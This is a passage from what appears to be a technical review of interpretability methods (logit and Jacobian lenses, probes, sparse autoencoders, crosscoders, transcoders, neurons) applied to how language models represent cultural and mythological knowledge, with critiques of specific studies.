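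Sakajo and colleagues also compared how the tokens of a sentence are arranged relative to one another. At each layer, they linked tokens with nearby states into a tree and counted the changes needed to turn one language's tree into another's. In the two multilingual models, German, Japanese, Chinese and Indonesian were close to English, while Guarani, Jinghpaw and Aranese were farther away. In Olmo3 7B, which they treat as a monolingual English model, all the other languages were about equally far from English.

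The second measure is consistent with a space that well-documented languages share and other languages share only partly. It also has a weakness, because tokenizers usually split text in rare languages into smaller fragments, which changes the shape of the tree regardless of what the model represents. Sakajo and colleagues correct for the number of tokens but can't correct for where the splits fall. Neither test shows that the middle layers use English itself.

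### From a god's name to a tradition and back

Chelombitko and colleagues combined the logit lens with a probe and with the models' own answers. Their 27 roles in ten traditions make 270 pairs, and the 18 open models come from eight families and have between 1.2 and 34 billion parameters. The measurements use different texts:

- For the probe, the text is a sentence such as "Zeus embodies the role of the supreme sky god". The probe receives the average of the states over the tokens of the name and predicts the tradition.
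- For free answers, a question gives the tradition and the role, and the model has to supply the name. It gets five phrasings, and an answer counts if at least three of them produce the name, allowing for small differences in spelling.
- For multiple choice, the question is similar, but the model picks from the ten names that fill the same role in the ten traditions.
- For the lens, they read the state at the last token of the free question and check at each layer whether the first fragment of the right name comes out on top.

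(They also swapped states between prompts, an experiment that belongs with the other causal tests.)

| Model | Probe: tradition from name | Multiple choice | Free answer in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | .79 | .20 | .09 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | .88 | .74 | .25 |
| Phi-4 | .86 | .86 | .31 |
| Gemma-4-31B | .69 | .95 | .43 |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | .88 | .95 | .35 |
| Mean of all 18 | .79 | .67 | .26 |

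Guessing would score .10 in the first two columns. Llama-3.2-1B did badly at multiple choice mainly because it rarely answered in the required format.

For names in Latin letters, spelling alone gives .60, and the probe clearly beat that in every model but the smallest Gemma. For names in their own scripts, spelling alone gives .80. The probe averaged only .53 at the embeddings, so the layers add a good deal of information, perhaps by joining the fragments of a name into something the model recognises. The best-scoring layer ranges from 10% to 96% of the way through the network, but accuracy is roughly flat after its initial rise, so these peaks are little evidence of where the information is.

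The lens results are more uniform. Chelombitko and colleagues define the onset as the first layer at which the right name ranks first for at least 5% of the pairs. This onset falls between 88% and 97% of the way through every model, with a median of 96%. In most models, the right name ranks first for fewer than 25% of the pairs at every layer. Greek and Roman names tend to appear first, about 1.3 layers before the others in a 32-layer model.

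Within a family, larger models generally have better probes and better answers, and the gap between the two scores shrinks a little. The paper gives inconsistent figures for Gemma-4-31B. Its main table lists an answer score of .43 and a gap of .26, while its table on model size lists .36 and .33. In the full results, .43 is the score for English questions and .36 is the score for questions in the traditions' own languages, so the table on model size seems to use the wrong score. With the English score, the gap in the Gemma family falls from .34 in the smallest model to .26 in the largest, a much clearer improvement than a fall to .33.

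### Asking in Finnish or Greek

The models also answered the same questions in a living language associated with each tradition, such as Finnish, Modern Greek, Italian for Roman mythology and Arabic for Egyptian. They did slightly better in English overall, averaging .23 against .19 (the scoring differs a little from the one above). The paper names three models that did better in the other languages, but its full results show this for only one of them, Tiny-Aya-Global, at .17 against .16. The other two, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen-3.6-27B, scored higher in English.

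The differences between traditions are larger. English was ahead by .24 for Greek mythology and .18 for Egyptian, and behind by .06 for Finnish and .07 for Chinese. Chelombitko and colleagues suggest that the better language is the one people mostly use to write about the tradition. For Mesopotamia, which has no suitable living language, both sets of questions were in English with slightly different wording, and the scores still differed by .04. The advantages for Finnish and Chinese are not much bigger than that, so I trust only the results that favour English.

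Answers to different phrasings in one language tended to be right or wrong together, with an average correlation of .57, compared with .29 across languages. Accepting a name the model found in either language raised the score from .26 to .34. Asking more often doesn't fully explain this gain. In the 12 models where the researchers tested this, the models gave at least one right answer for 50% of the pairs when asked ten questions in two languages, compared with 45% when asked ten questions in English.

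Chelombitko and colleagues conclude that the language of the question controls which parts of the same representation the model can put into words. But they ran the probe only on English sentences. A Finnish question could equally retrieve different facts from the weights, which would make the states themselves differ.

They also see their results as evidence against models being translation machines. They argue that if the stream held only a translated version of the question, without its cultural distinctions, the tradition usually couldn't be read from it. That doesn't follow, because a model could do everything in English internally and still distinguish a Finnish god from a Greek one, just as an English encyclopedia does.

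### Is the unembedding at fault?

The paper mainly concludes that the stream preserves the differences between cultures, which the unembedding then loses. Its evidence is the drop from .79 for the probe to .26 for free answers.

The probe maps "Ukko" to "Finnish", while the model has to do the reverse and produce "Ukko" from "Finnish" and a role. Many people could do the first task but not the second. The probe also has no access to the role, which comes after the name in its sentence. Being able to read a name's tradition from a state when the name is given therefore doesn't show whether the name is in the state at the end of a question that doesn't mention it.

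In the paper's figures, being able to read the tradition from a name hardly predicts, on average, whether the model can produce that name. The tradition was readable but the answer wrong for an average of 65% of the pairs, and both failed for 18%, which leaves 17% with a right answer. (The average of 26% in the table is higher, apparently because it comes from a later round of scoring.) The probe was right 79% of the time and the answer was wrong 83% of the time, so if the two outcomes were unrelated, we would expect $0.79 \times 0.83$, or 66%, in the first group. That group is therefore about as large as the probe's high accuracy and the model's low accuracy would make it without any link between them.

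The multiple-choice results partly answer this objection. Chance is one in ten, as it is for the probe, and the average score of .67 shows that most models can use the link between a name and its tradition, which the probe alone couldn't establish. Five models score higher on multiple choice than the probe does. Gemma-4-31B scores .95 to the probe's .69, so the probe clearly misses much of the information that model can use.

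But a model can solve these questions in the probe's direction, from name to tradition, by checking which of ten given names is Finnish. It doesn't have to recall a name, and it answers with a letter, so the names' unembedding vectors play no part. The drop from .67 to .26 is the difference between recognising a name and recalling it. The drop could come from a faulty unembedding, from an association in the weights that works better from name to tradition than in reverse, or from an attention head that fails to bring the name into the last column.

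Some of the drop probably comes from ambiguity in the questions. The three roles that models hardly ever get right are repeated transformation, a taboo against looking, and a man turning into a bird. For the first, the expected Greek answer is Proteus, but Zeus also changes shape often. The paper's main text describes one role as the supreme sky god, while its list of the data describes the same role as the thunder-god's weapon and still gives "Thor" as the expected answer. Giving the model ten options resolves these ambiguities, so they only affect the open questions.

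The evidence for a collapse onto Greek and Roman figures is also weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. When a model was wrong on all five phrasings, its answers began with the same word only 1.1% of the time, which looks more like guessing than like one dominant name replacing another. The best evidence for a collapse is that models chose the Greek counterpart in 49% of their errors on Roman multiple-choice questions, compared with 11% if errors were random. However, at least four roles, such as Prometheus, have the same name in both traditions, so unless the scoring allowed for this, some of these errors are choices between two identical options.

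The late onset in the logit lens doesn't settle the question either. The probe detects a name already in the text, while the lens tests for a name the model has yet to predict, in a different text and a different column, so we would expect the lens result to come later. The logit lens also tends to detect things late. Chelombitko and colleagues acknowledge this and expect a tuned lens to leave the order unchanged, though they didn't try one.

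A direct test would train a classifier to read the *name* from the final state at the last token of the question. If the classifier could read "Ukko" on questions it wasn't trained on, while the unembedding ranked another name higher, the fault would lie in the unembedding. If no classifier could find the name, the loss would have happened earlier, in the layers or in the weights.

The right repair depends on whether the model recalls the name but fails to output it, or can't recall it at all. Chelombitko and colleagues recommend changes on the output side, such as giving the model relevant documents or reranking its candidate answers, and they expect further training on texts from neglected cultures to do little for most of the errors. Documents would help in either case, since they supply the name. Reranking helps only if the right name is among the candidates. If the model can't recall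 the name at all, it may need further training on text about Finnish mythology.

### Turning states into sentences

CultureScope, which Chelombitko and colleagues contrast with their own project, is now called *CulTrace*. Its current version produces a sentence instead of the list of tokens. A second language model, the decoder, receives states from the model under study and a question about them, such as "What is the assistant thinking about?", and answers in plain English.

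The method builds on LatentQA, an earlier project that trained such decoders on pairs of states and descriptions. *CulTrace* trains a separate set of adapter weights for every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-4B and Ministral-8B, 102 sets in all. The decoder receives the states at its lowest layer, in place of a row of question marks. The states come from the tokens of an instruction ("Think about the answer…") that follows the cultural question, so the decoder never receives the states from the question's own tokens.

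In one example, the prompt was a question about the most common snacks at shopping malls in South Korea, and Llama answered with hotteok, a filled pancake. At layers 0 to 4, the decoder produced remarks about infinity and time. Its output then mentioned the cultural significance of a snack at layer 8, Japan at layers 10 to 14, Korean fried chicken at layer 18, and hotteok at layer 22.

Another language model sorted thousands of such sentences by content, and its labels matched those of human annotators about 97% of the time in a sample of 100. The order was much the same in all three models, with the topic of the question first, then a broad region or a wrong culture, then the right culture, and finally the answer.

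The layer at which the right culture first appeared differed a lot between countries. For Llama, which has 32 layers, and questions about everyday life, the averages were:

| Country | First layer naming the right culture |
|---|---|
| China | 12.8 |
| United States | 13.2 |
| South Korea | 15.5 |
| Iran | 16.5 |
| Azerbaijan | 18.4 |
| Algeria | 21.9 |

Algeria also came last in the other two models. Averaged over all layers, the decoder named the right culture 53% of the time for Spain and 7% for Algeria. Before naming Algeria, it often named North Africa, France or Morocco. *CulTrace* concludes that models misplace less documented cultures while they are still narrowing down the question, and suggests intervening in the middle layers, whereas Chelombitko and colleagues would work on the output.

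The decoder is itself a capable language model, so its output may reflect its own knowledge rather than the states it is given. To check this, *CulTrace* had the model being studied explain its answer, then compared that explanation with what the decoder had produced from states recorded beforehand. From layer 6 on, the decoder's output was closer to the explanation than when it received random vectors or states from science questions.

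That rules out a decoder that ignores its input, but not one that gets only the topic and country from the states and generates the rest itself, because any two sentences about Korean snacks will resemble each other more than either resembles a sentence about physics. *CulTrace* withheld the question's own tokens from the decoder for this reason, but the instruction comes after the question, so attention may have copied the question's content into the instruction's states.

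I am more doubtful because of a further check, in which the decoders had to recover facts such as a country's currency from the states of a phrase that mentioned the country. For each model, their accuracy varied by less than .03 from layer to layer. The lowest layers can hardly have retrieved a currency yet, so the decoders probably supplied much of the information themselves.

The decoders' wrong answers raise the same doubt. When Llama's decoders were wrong, they named Japan most often, whatever the country, and Gemma's mostly named the United States. *CulTrace* treats these as the models' default cultures. Ministral's most common wrong answer was the Inuit, which seems an unlikely default for a language model, though a decoder might plausibly produce it when given little information. Asking the decoders to name a culture from states unrelated to culture would show where this tendency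 comes from.

Even if every sentence is faithful, the finding concerns how late a country, usually named in the question, becomes readable at the instruction tokens. The mythology probe instead reads a tradition at a name from that tradition. A model could easily recognise Ukko as Finnish within a few layers but need many more to carry "Finnish" from the middle of a question to its end.

### Words the model is disposed to say

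*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, corrects the logit lens in another way. Where the tuned lens learns to predict the model's output, their Jacobian lens measures what a small change to a state would do to it. For each layer they compute

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[ \frac{\partial x^{(L)}_{t'}}{\partial x^{(l)}_t} \right],$$

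the average effect of a change at token $t$ on the last state at that token and at every later token $t'$, over 1,000 texts. The readout is then

$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(J_l\, x^{(l)}_t)\right).$$

For the state after attention in the toy model, $J$ is the same matrix as the translator above, because the MLP there is linear. In a real model the two can differ. If states about Finland contain a feature that often occurs with the word "sauna" but doesn't affect whether the model says it, a tuned lens can use the feature, while the Jacobian lens should give it no weight. Because $J$ is averaged over many texts and later tokens, the Jacobian lens also finds words that the model is disposed to say at some point if the occasion arises, not just the next word.

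In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to count to five and introspect. Besides the counting, the lens showed words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness" in the middle layers, along with "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the answer.

Each token in the vocabulary has its own direction at each layer. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of points that can be produced by adding a few of these directions with positive weights, and they choose how many to allow. The J-space isn't a separate part of the stream, because there are more tokens than dimensions and the directions together may span the whole stream. Most of the features a model represents lie outside the J-space.

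The readouts are noisy in roughly the first third of the layers. After that they show coherent concepts, until the last few layers, where they show the predicted next token instead. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, also place the J-space in a band of intermediate layers. Their title refers to the theory that many brain processes share a small workspace. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) makes the same comparison, likening the J-space to thoughts that people can describe and control. When the J-space was suppressed, a model could still write fluently and parse its input, but it did poorly on more complex reasoning.

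The band roughly matches the layers where *CulTrace* found cultures, about 40% to 70% of the way through Llama. The models and methods are different, so this may be a coincidence. The J-space may explain why a probe and a vocabulary readout could give different results about culture even at the same layer and token. The states could separate Finnish from Estonian customs along directions that affect the model's answers without making it likely to output "Finnish". A probe would then find the difference even though the lens listed no cultural word. The basic Jacobian lens also covers only concepts that fit in a single token, which excludes many of the names in the mythology study, almost certainly including "Väinämöinen".

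## Learned dictionaries and features that span layers

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of directions without the labels that probes need or the model's tokens, which vocabulary readouts depend on. It trains on millions of states and learns to rebuild each one from only a few of these directions. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each direction and name it, for example "Finland".

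### How a sparse autoencoder rebuilds a state

The encoder turns a state $x$ into a list of feature activations $z$, and the decoder turns the activations back into an approximate state $\hat{x}$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction $d_i$ of one feature, and $z_i$ is how strongly that feature is active. The list $z$ is much longer than the state, because the model packs more features into the stream than it has dimensions. Training minimises

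$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1,$$

where the first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second, the sum of the activations, pushes most of them to zero.

In a small example, the stream has three numbers and the dictionary has the features Finland $(1, 0, 0)$, mythology $(0, 1, 0)$ and tax law $(0, 0, 1)$. The encoder uses the same three directions, with biases of −0.2, −0.2 and −1. For the state $(3, 4, 0.5)$, the activations are 2.8, 3.8 and 0, the last because 0.5 − 1 is negative. The reconstruction is $(2.8, 3.8, 0)$, and its squared error is 0.33. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.66, so the loss is 0.99. The SAE represents the state as Finland plus mythology, slightly understates both, and omits the small tax law component.

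Many of the studies below use Gemma Scope, a public set of dictionaries for Google's Gemma models. Unlike the version above, these dictionaries leave an activation unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and set it to zero otherwise, and the penalty counts the active features instead of adding up their activations (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026, *Steering LLMs?*). In the example, such an SAE could return 3 and 4 exactly.

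### What "feature 4,012 at layer 20" asserts

The phrase means that entry 4,012 of one particular dictionary, trained on states from layer 20, has a certain direction and is active on certain texts. The number is arbitrary, and another dictionary for the same layer may have no similar entry.

The width of the dictionary affects which features are active. Suppose a wider one also has a feature for Finnish mythology, with the direction $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$. It can write $(3, 4, 0)$ as 5 times that direction, whereas Finland and mythology together need activations that sum to 7. Training favours the smaller sum, so the Finland feature has to be inactive on this text. This happens if its encoder row is $(1, -0.75, 0)$, which gives 3 for the state $(3, 0, 0)$ but 0 for $(3, 4, 0)$. Researchers call this absorption, and a stronger sparsity penalty also encourages it. The state still has a 3 along the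 Finland direction, so an inactive feature is poor evidence that the information is missing.

The features an SAE learns also depend on the random seed. Paulo and Belrose, in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. In one case, two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on an MLP of Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30% of their features. It is therefore safer to treat a dictionary as one usable description of the states than as a list of the model's parts.

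### One feature under several names

Researchers usually train a separate dictionary for each layer. If the MLP of layer 9 writes a Finland direction that stays in the stream until layer 20, twelve dictionaries can each learn an entry for it, with an unrelated index number in each. For Gemma-2-9B, 42 dictionaries of 16,384 features make about 688,000 entries, and nobody can tell from the index numbers how many distinct features there are.

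Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, searched these dictionaries for cultural features, and their catalogue contains a good example. Entry 8496 appears at layers 0, 1, 2 and 3, with a different automatically generated label at each: Spanish and related nationalities; languages and proficiency; Chinese culture or people; and language references. The same number is unlikely to come up four times by chance. The dictionaries probably started training from the same random values, and one persisting feature ended up in the same slot each time.

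There are several ways of following a feature from layer to layer.

**Matching decoder directions** works with existing dictionaries. The researcher computes the cosine between the decoder direction of each feature at layer 20 and that of each feature at layer 21, then pairs the most similar ones. Repeating this for all neighbouring layers links the pairs into chains, each starting at the layer where a feature has no partner in the layer below. In Gemma-2-9B, whose residual stream has 3,584 numbers, the closest of 16,384 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.07, so a match at 0.7 is not due to chance. In *Mechanistic Permutability*, Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) first built each feature's activation threshold into its weights so that they could compare features on different scales. They found that features in Gemma 2 persist over several layers. Chains probably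 understate how long features persist, because a chain breaks whenever one dictionary fails to learn the feature or the model moves the information to a new direction.

**A multi-layer SAE** is a single dictionary trained on states from every layer, so each feature has the same number at every layer. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues introduced it in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024). They found that a feature was often active at only one layer for a given token, and that layer varied between tokens, although they had expected features to switch on at some layer and stay on. In larger models, features were active at more layers.

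This can be true even if writes stay in the sum. Suppose states grow by 4.5% per layer, as in GPT2-XL, and the researcher rescales them all to the same length before training. A feature with an activation of 1.2 and a threshold of 1 would then switch off after five layers, although its write is still in the stream unchanged. A multi-layer SAE also gives each feature one direction for the whole network, so a feature whose direction changes between layers looks like one feature ending and another beginning.

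**A crosscoder** allows for rotation. The version that compares parallel streams came up earlier; the original reads the states of all layers at one token and rebuilds each of them from one shared list of activations:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_l W_{\text{enc}}^{(l)} x^{(l)} + b\Big), \qquad \hat{x}^{(l)} = W_{\text{dec}}^{(l)} z + b^{(l)}.$$

Each feature has its own vector at every layer, and the vector's length shows how much the feature contributes there. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) found that most features peak at a particular layer and weaken on either side. Some fade abruptly, while many have vectors of substantial length across most of the network.

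A crosscoder can place the start of a feature too early. Suppose the model first computes a "Finnish god" feature for Ukko at layer 12. The feature's activation also helps predict the token's embedding, because it narrows down which name the token belongs to. The crosscoder may therefore give the feature a nonzero decoder vector at layer 0, before the model has computed it. Rescaling can also make a feature that persists through later layers look as if it fades.

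**A transcoder** imitates a sublayer's computation. It receives the input of an MLP and learns to predict the MLP's output through a sparse layer of features:

$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - W_{\text{dec}}\, \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}) - b_{\text{dec}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1.$$

A feature's encoder row shows what in the stream triggers it, and its decoder column shows what it then writes. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, judged transcoder features about as interpretable as SAE features. Multiplying a decoder column at one layer by an encoder row at a later layer gives the direct connection between two features, a sparse version of the virtual weights described earlier.

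An ordinary transcoder still splits a feature into several when several MLPs write it in turn. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from the stream at one layer and can write to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one. This shows the layer where each feature starts but not how long it persists, because a write can remain in the stream long after the last MLP has added to it. When the largest such transcoder replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model, it reproduced the model's top next token for only half of the test prompts.

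### Presence and authorship

An SAE trained on the stream after layer 20 can show that Finland is present there, but not which earlier sublayers wrote it. A researcher can trace this by splitting the encoder's input by sublayer. If the encoder row $w$ has a dot product of 3 with the state, and 2.5 of that comes from the attention output of layer 9, that sublayer supplied most of the feature.

An SAE trained on one sublayer's output, before it is added to the residual stream, shows directly whether that sublayer wrote a feature, since the output contains nothing from other sublayers. If a Finland feature is active in the output of layer 9's MLP, that MLP wrote it. The MLP may only have copied or strengthened a Finland feature already in its input, though, and a transcoder is better for detecting this. Neither method helps much when attention brings "Finnish" into a column from an earlier token,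 because a transcoder of the MLPs doesn't explain attention.

### Which features carry a country label

Khanuja and colleagues used ordinary stream dictionaries, one per layer, for Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Their data were 4,334 short statements about 22 countries and nations, with the United Kingdom, England and Scotland as separate labels. About half the statements came from CANDLE, a collection of cultural statements from the web, and these all name the country. GPT-4.1 wrote the other half and was instructed to choose lesser-known customs and leave out country names, nationalities and places.

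For each statement and each feature, they recorded the highest activation at any token. They then computed the mutual information between that activation $A$ and the country label $C$,

$$I(A; C) = \sum_{a, c} P(a, c) \log \frac{P(a, c)}{P(a)\, P(c)},$$

which measures how much knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the country. With two equally common countries, a feature active on every statement about one and none about the other provides one bit. A feature that responds equally to both, such as one for breakfast, provides nothing. Features from all layers competed in one ranking, and the top ones entered the selection until they accounted for a tenth of the total. (An appendix describes the threshold as the top 10% of features instead, but the one count it gives, 4,473, is about 1% at most of the entries in Gemma-2-2B's dictionaries.)

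Selecting features by their highest activation over all tokens gives each feature's layer and direction but discards the token where that activation occurred.

The layers that the selected features of Gemma-2-2B came from depended heavily on the texts. The table shows the share of selected features that came from different layers.

| Layer | CANDLE statements only | With the added statements |
|---|---|---|
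| 0 | 14.11% | 0.17% |
| 1 | 4.20% | 0.44% |
| 5 | 3.80% | 2.01% |
| 16–24, each | 1.7–2.9% | 5.0–7.1% |

When every statement contains "Canada" or "Canadian", the dictionary for layer 0 already separates the countries, so a researcher would place cultural information at the bottom of the network. After adding statements without such names, the researcher would place it in the upper half, even though the model is the same.

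For Gemma-2-9B, Khanuja and colleagues describe a hierarchy in which layers 0 to 15 detect words such as "Indian" and layers 33 to 41 represent cuisine, institutions and politics. Their catalogue of features fits this hierarchy only loosely. Features for Italian cuisine appear at layers 10 and 12 and one for Mexican cuisine at layer 9, while layer 38 has a feature for references to "American". Some features they list as unique to one country are shared with others. One for Islam, at layer 38, represents both Turkey and Egypt, and one for places and people in China is listed both as unique to China and as shared by four Asian countries. Russia's features mostly concern sanctions, which probably reflects the English-language texts the model learned from more than Russian culture.

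They also trained linear probes on the raw states, using statements with the country names removed. The best probe reached 53.2% macro-F1, which balances missed and false detections and weights every country equally, against 4.5% for guessing. Scores rose towards the later layers but exceeded 30% in every layer. Some of the remaining words still point to a country, as "gelato" does to Italy. They did not compare the probes with a classifier based on word counts, which would have shown how much of the 30% such words explain.

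### What the model assumes when nobody names a country

A country's prototype is the average of the selected features over all statements about that country. To find a model's default culture, Khanuja and colleagues gave it about two dozen creative-writing prompts that named no country, such as a request for a story about a boy and his kite. They computed each response's features, subtracted the average of all prototypes from these features and from each prototype, and assigned the response to the country whose prototype had the highest cosine similarity to it. In Gemma-2-9B, 33.1% of the responses were closest to the United States and 26.9% to the United Kingdom.

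The method assigns every response to a country, even an explanation of photosynthesis. The invented example in the paper's appendix, which has three features (rice, baseball and tea), shows how this can go wrong. The prototypes are $(4.67, 0, 1.67)$ for Japan, $(0, 4.33, 0)$ for the United States and $(0, 0, 5)$ for the United Kingdom. A response that activates none of the features is $(0, 0, 0)$. After the average is subtracted, its cosine is 0.26 with the United States, −0.14 with Japan and −0.16 with the United Kingdom. The method would therefore count a text with no cultural content as American, because the American prototype overlaps least with the average.

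We can't tell from the example whether this happens with the real prototypes, because it depends on their sizes. One of the prompts also asks about the Titanic, a British ship. Although the 60% figure is less credible, the general finding of an English-speaking default is still credible because CultureLens reached it by a different method, comparing answers with documented norms.

### Steering with the selected features

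To steer towards a country, Khanuja and colleagues subtracted the average prototype of the other 21 countries from the target's prototype, and used the decoder to turn the difference $\delta$ into a direction in the stream:

$$v = W_{\text{dec}}\, \delta, \qquad x' = x + \alpha v.$$

They did this at every layer, or at every fourth layer for the widest dictionaries of the two larger models. The problem of several names also affects this experiment. If a feature keeps the same direction and strength through 20 layers, it is added 20 times. Since additions stay in the stream, $\alpha = 0.5$ amounts to ten times the difference between the prototypes by the last of those layers. The experiment therefore can't show at which layer the addition matters.

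Two language models compared each steered response with an unsteered response to a prompt that began "I am from", followed by the country. They judged how faithful the responses were to the culture and how rare their concepts were. When the two models chose different responses, the comparison counted as a tie. The results below are for Gemma-2-9B with the 16,384-feature dictionaries.

| Compared with naming the country | Steering wins | Naming the country wins |
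|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, steering alone | 48% | 24% |
| Rarity, steering alone | 53% | 17% |

Steering combined with the country name won 55% of the comparisons on faithfulness and 59% on rarity. Results varied by country. Steering alone won 19 of 25 comparisons for Thailand and lost 3, but for Egypt it won 5 and lost 11. Steering won more comparisons than it lost for Egypt only when the prompt also named the country.

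Khanuja and colleagues conclude that models often have the rarer knowledge but don't produce it. However, their comparison somewhat favors steering. For each country, they chose the smallest $\alpha$ at which the steered responses outscored the prompted ones while remaining fluent, and they don't mention using separate prompts to choose it. The prompt "I am from Thailand" also doesn't ask for anything Thai, let alone anything obscure. A prompt requesting little-known local customs would have been a stronger baseline.

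The judges may also reward clichés. When the request for a story about a boy and his kite named Egypt and the model was steered towards that country, it wrote about a narrator called Ka-Ra and a kite covered in hieroglyphs. The judges gave this story 6 for faithfulness, and gave 5 to an unsteered story about a boy called Youssef. The experiment also doesn't show that the dictionary was needed, because it included no comparison with a random direction or a simple difference of average states.

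### A feature that predicts resistance but barely affects it

CultureLens tests a single feature against a random control. In an appendix, Arif and colleagues applied public SAEs to a model's states just before it answered prompts that name a country and assert a false norm. They tried to predict whether the answer would resist the norm, using the best single feature, all active features, or the whole state.

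| AUROC for predicting resistance | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single feature | .62 | .66 | .83–.87 |
| All active features | .72 | .79 | not given |
| Full state | .78 | .83 | .91–.92 |

Qwen's figures are for layers 34 and above, out of 64. Before layer 30, none of its features exceeded .61. The outcome seems to be concentrated in a few features only in Qwen, but the dictionaries for Llama and Gemma were poor. At almost every layer, their reconstruction error was larger than the variation in states between prompts, so predicting the average state every time would have been more accurate. Better dictionaries might reveal a single strong feature in Llama or Gemma as well.

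The Qwen feature at layer 34 signals that the model is about to depart from what the prompt stated, whether or not it should. The feature was active on 60% of prompts with a false norm and 19% of those with a true one, which would also fit a feature that detects falsehood. But when the stated norm was true, it was active for 65% of the answers that failed to match the norm and only 17% of those that matched.

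Arif and colleagues then changed the feature while Qwen wrote its answers, using

$$x' = x + (v - z_i)\, d_i,$$

which sets the activation to $v$ and leaves everything else in the state alone, including whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct. Without any change, 46.2% of 200 answers resisted the false norm. Switching the feature off left the rate at 46.2%. Switching it on raised it to 49.5%, which is 3.5 points more than with a random feature (95% interval 0.0 to 7.0), and tripling its strength didn't raise the rate any further. The wording changed in at least 83% of answers, so the edits did reach the output. By layer 34 the outcome probably depends on many directions, and this feature is a good summary of them with little influence of its own.

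### How far the criticism of dictionaries reaches

The same gap between prediction and control appears in multiple-choice tests unrelated to culture. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) used SAE features of two small Gemma 3 models to predict wrong answers on eight datasets, with an average AUROC of .715. Many of the predictive features responded to the letter of the right option, the prompt's layout or the order of the answers. After filtering these out, the researchers altered 55 of the remaining features one at a time.

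Editing the features at the question and option tokens shifted the model's preference between right and wrong answers by .187 logits on average, compared with .146 for random active features. Of 41,280 edits, 35 turned a wrong answer into a right one and 36 did the opposite. At the last token of the prompt, the random features had the larger effect.

They also tested features chosen by an earlier method, HalluSAE, and report that 95.5% failed their filter. The filter ranks features on four measures and rejects any feature in the top fifth on at least one. If the measures were unrelated, 59% of all features would fail, so the 95.5% rate is high but weaker evidence against HalluSAE than it seems. The stronger evidence is that the HalluSAE features shifted preferences at the last token more than ten times as much as the selected features did, without correcting detectably more answers.

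A third complaint is that SAE features are weak at steering models. In AxBench, a 2025 benchmark that tests methods for making models work a given concept into their answers, SAE features did worse than simple alternatives, especially prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen reply that the features had the wrong labels. Language models had written the labels from texts that activated each feature. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched features with the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best pairs. A feature for baseball, for example, should be active often in posts tagged "baseball" and rarely elsewhere.

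For several Stack Exchange forums, features from layers 17 and 32 of Gemma-2-9B had steering scores close to those AxBench reported for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small additional matrices. Randomly chosen features with their old labels scored about as badly as before. Leaving out the method's filter for features that directly affect the output made little difference, so features that matched a tag well also tended to produce its topic.

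The result supports steering with some features, not with whole dictionaries. Jørgensen and Hansen tested the best matches and tuned the strength for each, whereas AxBench had used one strength for all. The new labels were also easier, since prompting improved with them too. LoRA might have improved as well, but its score comes from the older concepts. With the new labels, prompting still scored higher overall, though feature steering nearly matched it on the part of the score that measures whether the concept appears. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and recommend it more for research than for products.

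The property a feature represents seems to matter at least as much as its label. In *LangFIR*, Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026) looked for features specific to a language by taking those active in all 100 sentences and discarding those also active on strings of random tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, this left fewer than five features per language at their default layer, about 90% of the way up. Removing two features at a single layer made the model clearly worse at predicting text in that language and hardly affected other languages. The effects were larger in later layers. English was the exception, perhaps because its features are mixed with general concepts.

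Wong and colleagues found language-specific features mainly in the earliest and latest layers. With a separate dictionary for each layer, German could have one feature near the input and another near the output, or a single feature could persist while the middle dictionaries represent it differently. Matching feature directions across layers would help to distinguish these possibilities. The contrast with Qwen's resistance feature is easier to explain. The language of a text affects nearly every token the model writes, so one direction can have a large effect on the loss. Whether a host should open a present right away depends on the country, the norm and the situation together, and changing one feature after the model has combined them may come too late to affect the answer.

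## Neurons that write culture to the stream

The neurons of an MLP are part of the model itself, whereas a sparse autoencoder is added by researchers and can produce a different dictionary if it is trained again. Each neuron is in one layer and writes along one direction, so finding the neurons behind a piece of cultural knowledge would mostly locate it. The title of *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) summarizes the case for studying neurons directly. But two methods from 2025 place culture neurons at different depths, even in the same model.

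### An MLP as a store of associations

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, described an MLP as a set of stored pairs. Leaving out the biases, its output is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i,$$

where each neuron $i$ has a key $k_i$, through which it reads the state, and a value $v_i$, the direction it writes. (An attention head computes its keys and values from the text, but these are fixed weights.) The dot product measures how well the state matches the key, and the function $f$ sets poor matches to zero.

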